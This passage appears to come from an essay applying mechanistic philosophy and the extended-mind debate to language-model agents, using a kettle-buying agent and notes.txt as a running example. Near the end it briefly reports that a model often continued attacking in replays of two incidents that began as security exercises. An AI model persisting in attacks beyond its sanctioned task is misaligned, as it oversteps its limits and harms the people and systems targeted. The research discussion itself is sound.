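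Krickel's *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* describes how David Kaplan applied the mutual manipulability test to human thinking. In one study, people copying a pattern of coloured blocks kept glancing back at the original instead of memorising it. The task changed their eye movements, and they were much slower when they had to keep their gaze fixed, so the eye movements pass the test. Gravity fails because nothing people do in the task changes it, even though changing gravity could affect how they do the task.

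Now suppose an agent has to buy "the kettle Sam wants", and the phenomenon we want to explain runs from the user's request to the order. As before, the agent saves Sam's price limit in notes.txt.

| Candidate | Does changing it change the purchase? | Does doing the task change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | No |
| notes.txt | Yes, if the agent uses it | Yes, the agent writes in it |
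| The harness's program | Yes | No |
| The prompts the harness builds | Yes | Yes |
| The price on a product page | Yes | Usually not |
| The basket page | Yes | Yes |
| Power supply | Yes, cutting it ends the run | Yes, the chips draw more power |

The basket and the price on the web page get different results, since the agent fills the basket but only reads the price. It is stranger that the weights, which interpretability researchers spend most of their time on, fail half of the test while the power supply passes both halves.

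Craver's answer leaves open whether the weights are a component, because they fail only half of the test. Passing both halves is enough to show that something is a component, and only failing both rules it out. That doesn't help with the power supply, which passes both.

Krickel raises a similar problem with legs, which pass the test for being part of the mechanism for finding the way out of a maze, though nobody thinks walking is part of spatial memory. Krickel proposes that a component of a mechanism counts as cognitive only if it isn't specific to one behaviour. For the kettle agent, the tool that sends its clicks to the browser would correspond to the legs. A notes file that the agent uses for many kinds of task has a better claim to count as cognitive.

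### The 2021 revision

Critics also found a logical problem in the test. The test requires a researcher to change the whole behaviour and see the effect on a part, but a whole can't cause changes in its own parts. For example, saying a sentence doesn't cause someone to say its first half, because saying the first half is part of saying the sentence.

Craver and colleagues avoid this by replacing "the whole behaviour" with its start and its end. For the agent, these are the request and the order. Three experiments and one extra condition are then jointly enough to show that a component belongs:

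1. **Block it.** Start the task while preventing the component's activity, and check whether the end changes. For notes.txt, delete the note and see what the agent buys.
2. **Drive it.** Produce the component's activity artificially, and check whether the end follows. Remove Sam's email, write the note by hand, and see whether the agent still orders a blue kettle under £30.
3. **Watch it.** Start the task normally, and check whether the component becomes active on the way to the end. Here, the agent reads the email and writes the note.
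4. **Match it.** The activity in the first two experiments must be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity in the third.

The power supply no longer counts as part of the mechanism. Cutting it stops the run, and the run draws power, but supplying more power doesn't make the model order a kettle.

The matching condition deals with a mistake that interpretability researchers can easily make. Brushing a worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and making it fire much too fast can kill the neuron. But brushing never does, so the two findings don't form one causal chain. Aghzal and colleagues had this problem when amplifying an MLP produced errors unlike their web agent's natural ones. Off-policy edits to a model's reasoning can also fail the condition.

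The revised test still misses some real components. A bicycle needs its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and changing the bracket's shape can't drive the bicycle. Similarly, the run depends on the weights staying as they are. The test can also miss one of two kidneys, because the other takes over when a surgeon removes it. Backup attention heads do the same in a network.

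So the revised test doesn't settle whether the weights or the power supply are part of the mechanism. They differ in that different changes to the weights can lead the agent to buy different kettles, whereas changes to the power supply can do little except stop it. But this difference wouldn't exclude legs, since different steps lead to different places, and Krickel also finds this kind of specificity of little help in that case.

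Craver and colleagues conclude that being part of a mechanism means lying causally between its start and its end. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that this revised account keeps the spirit of the original. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* objects that it reduces the relation between parts and wholes to ordinary causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third.

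That matters less to someone studying an agent, because activation patching already measures mediation. In practice, it matters more that what counts as the mechanism depends on where the researcher sets the start and end of the phenomenon. If it starts when a prompt reaches the network and ends with the next action, the activations lie in between but notes.txt doesn't. If it starts with the user's request and ends with the order, notes.txt and the basket page also lie in between.

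### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers go further and say that things outside a person's head can be part of their mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers propose that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does what we would call thinking inside the head.

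Their main argument is about beliefs:

1. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed this before she recalled it.
2. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too.
3. What makes a piece of information a belief is the part it plays in guiding action, so whether it is inside the body doesn't matter in itself.
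4. The notebook plays the same part for Otto as memory does for Inga.
5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

"The Extended Mind" adds a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has mistakenly written "51st Street" in his notebook as the museum's address. The twin walks to 51st Street. If beliefs explain where people walk, Otto and his twin have different beliefs, and the difference is in their notebooks rather than their heads.

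One could say instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does. For an agent, though, researchers often want to know about that step. If the agent overspends, it matters whether it never opened notes.txt, misread the spending limit there, or read the limit correctly and ignored it. Treating the file as something the agent already "believes" would hide the differences between these failures.

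The argument depends most on the fourth step. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily access it, and automatically trusts what he reads. They add that he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down, but they are less sure that this is necessary.

An agent's files don't reliably meet these conditions. In studies by Abrahamsson and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, agents sometimes failed to consult what was stored, rejected it or made little use of it. A researcher therefore has to check whether the agent consults a file and acts on what it contains.

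In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, which gives a GPT model an outside store of 58 of Clark's own publications, nearly a million words. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. The store clearly affects the answers, but Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system. The software searches the store, and the model doesn't write anything to it. An agent that decides when to open notes.txt and what to save there is closer to Otto.

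### Being coupled and being part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of a coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of concluding that something is part of a thinking process because it interacts with one. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Their serious example is a nerve whose signal makes a muscle contract, though releasing the signal isn't part of the contraction.

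Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves states whose meaning doesn't derive from social convention. They argue that Otto's brain states have this kind of meaning, unlike the words in his notebook. It isn't obvious how to apply this criterion to a language model, whose activations get whatever meaning they have from training on text whose own meaning is conventional.

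In a reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark points out that a single neuron doesn't think, so a notebook doesn't have to be cognitive by itself to be part of a cognitive system. It only has to be connected to the rest of the system in the right way. An explanation of an agent can largely avoid the question of what is "cognitive", because a file can be part of the mechanism for a purchase whether or not it is part of a mind. But Adams and Aizawa's warning still applies. The shop's server interacts with the agent all the time, but that doesn't make it part of the mechanism by which the agent chooses between two kettles.

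The philosopher Anthony Chemero, whom Froese and colleagues quote, makes the strongest claim on the other side. He says that if an agent and its environment are coupled nonlinearly, they form a single system that can't be decomposed, so there is no fallacy. Froese and colleagues built their pair of one-neuron agents to support this claim.

Linearity seems to be the wrong thing to look at. Suppose $x$ describes an agent, $I$ its other inputs and $y$ its environment:

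$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + I(t) + 0.01\tanh(y).$$

The coupling is nonlinear, but the last term never exceeds 0.01 in size, so leaving the environment out changes $x$ by at most 0.01, even if $y$ depends on $x$ in turn. Kennaway's controller, by contrast, has entirely linear equations, yet nobody could predict its output from the controller alone. Whether the environment can be left out depends on how strongly and how quickly the parts affect each other, as in Simon's building.

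Nobody can work out what a closely coupled pair will do by watching each half in isolation. The pair "can't be decomposed" in that sense, but it doesn't follow that studying the halves is useless. Beer's map of an agent's responses to stationary objects helped explain which falling shapes it caught. Froese and colleagues themselves say that analysing what each component contributes is helpful.

*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* also replies to Adams and Aizawa, arguing that continuous two-way causation in a dynamical system is itself a way of being part of a whole. This describes Beer's agent better than a language-model agent, because Beer's agent moves while its neurons are still responding to what it sees. A language model and its environment mostly take turns, so a researcher can stop between any two turns and examine either one separately.

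Froese and colleagues also need to avoid counting everything that affects an agent as part of it, so they count an outside signal only if it depends on the agent as well as influencing it. This agrees with the table above, where the basket page passes and a fixed price doesn't. But the rule still requires choosing which phenomenon to explain. Muscles send signals back to the nervous system about how far they have stretched, so nerves and muscles depend on each other. That makes both of them parts of the mechanism for walking, but Adams and Aizawa can still be right that the nerve isn't part of the contraction.

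### Three units of explanation

A researcher explaining an agent can study the network alone, the network with its harness, or both together with the environment. Which one is best depends on the question:

| Question | Network | Network with harness | Both with environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action in this context? | Enough, if the context is the full prompt | Explains how the prompt came to be | Explains where its contents came from |
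| Why did this run end this way? | Explains each response | Explains what the model could see and do | Needed for the outcome |
| Why does this behaviour recur across environments? | Likely source if it persists in new harnesses | Likely source if it stops when the harness changes | Likely source if the environments share a feature that many models respond to alike |

The network is enough for a single action because the prompt screens off everything else. Once the prompt $c_t$ is fixed, the state of the environment $E_t$ makes no further difference to the probability of the action:

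$$P(a_t \mid c_t, E_t) = \pi(a_t \mid c_t).$$

The shop may have sold its last £24 kettle a second ago, but the network can't respond to that until a page shows it.

Explaining a whole run requires looking at the environment and the harness as well as the network. An unexpected delivery charge can put the agent over budget, and Lewis found that a harness that manages a small context window well can help the same model solve more tasks. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, similarly distinguishes a bare language model from software that uses one, since many commercial products also include a search engine or a way to run code. A claim about what "the model" can do may be true only of the product, not of the network inside it.

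To explain recurring behaviour, a researcher can change the model, the harness and the environment one at a time and see which change stops it. Claude Mythos 5 often continued attacking in replays of two separate incidents. This makes the network a good place to look for the cause, although both incidents began as security exercises and the model may have responded to that. By contrast, the shop's failure rate largely determines how many requests a persistent agent sends, so the main cause of that number is outside the network.

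These distinctions settle some of the disagreement with Leahy, whose argument is about how runs end, while the reply about fixed weights is about single actions. Resampling can measure how much of the variation between runs comes from the environment.

Much of the dispute over Otto is about which concept to use. Adams and Aizawa would presumably agree that Otto will walk to 51st Street if someone changes the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say they are proposing how people should use the word "belief", not describing how people normally use it, and changing the notebook again wouldn't settle whether to accept that proposal.

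Adams and Aizawa make one testable claim, that brains process information according to different principles from tools and notebooks. A researcher could run a similar test on an agent by training one copy of a model until it memorises Sam's £30 limit, giving another copy the limit in notes.txt, and patching both at the moment they reject the £34 kettle. If the same attention heads and MLPs carry the limit to that decision in both copies, stored facts and notes work alike at that point. If they don't, treating the file as just another kind of memory would hide a real difference.

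Which question to ask depends on what the explanation is for. A company that only needs to stop its agent from overspending can have the harness refuse any order above £30, without finding out why the model tried to place one. But if the company plans to use the same model in a different harness, it needs to know whether the overspending comes from the network.
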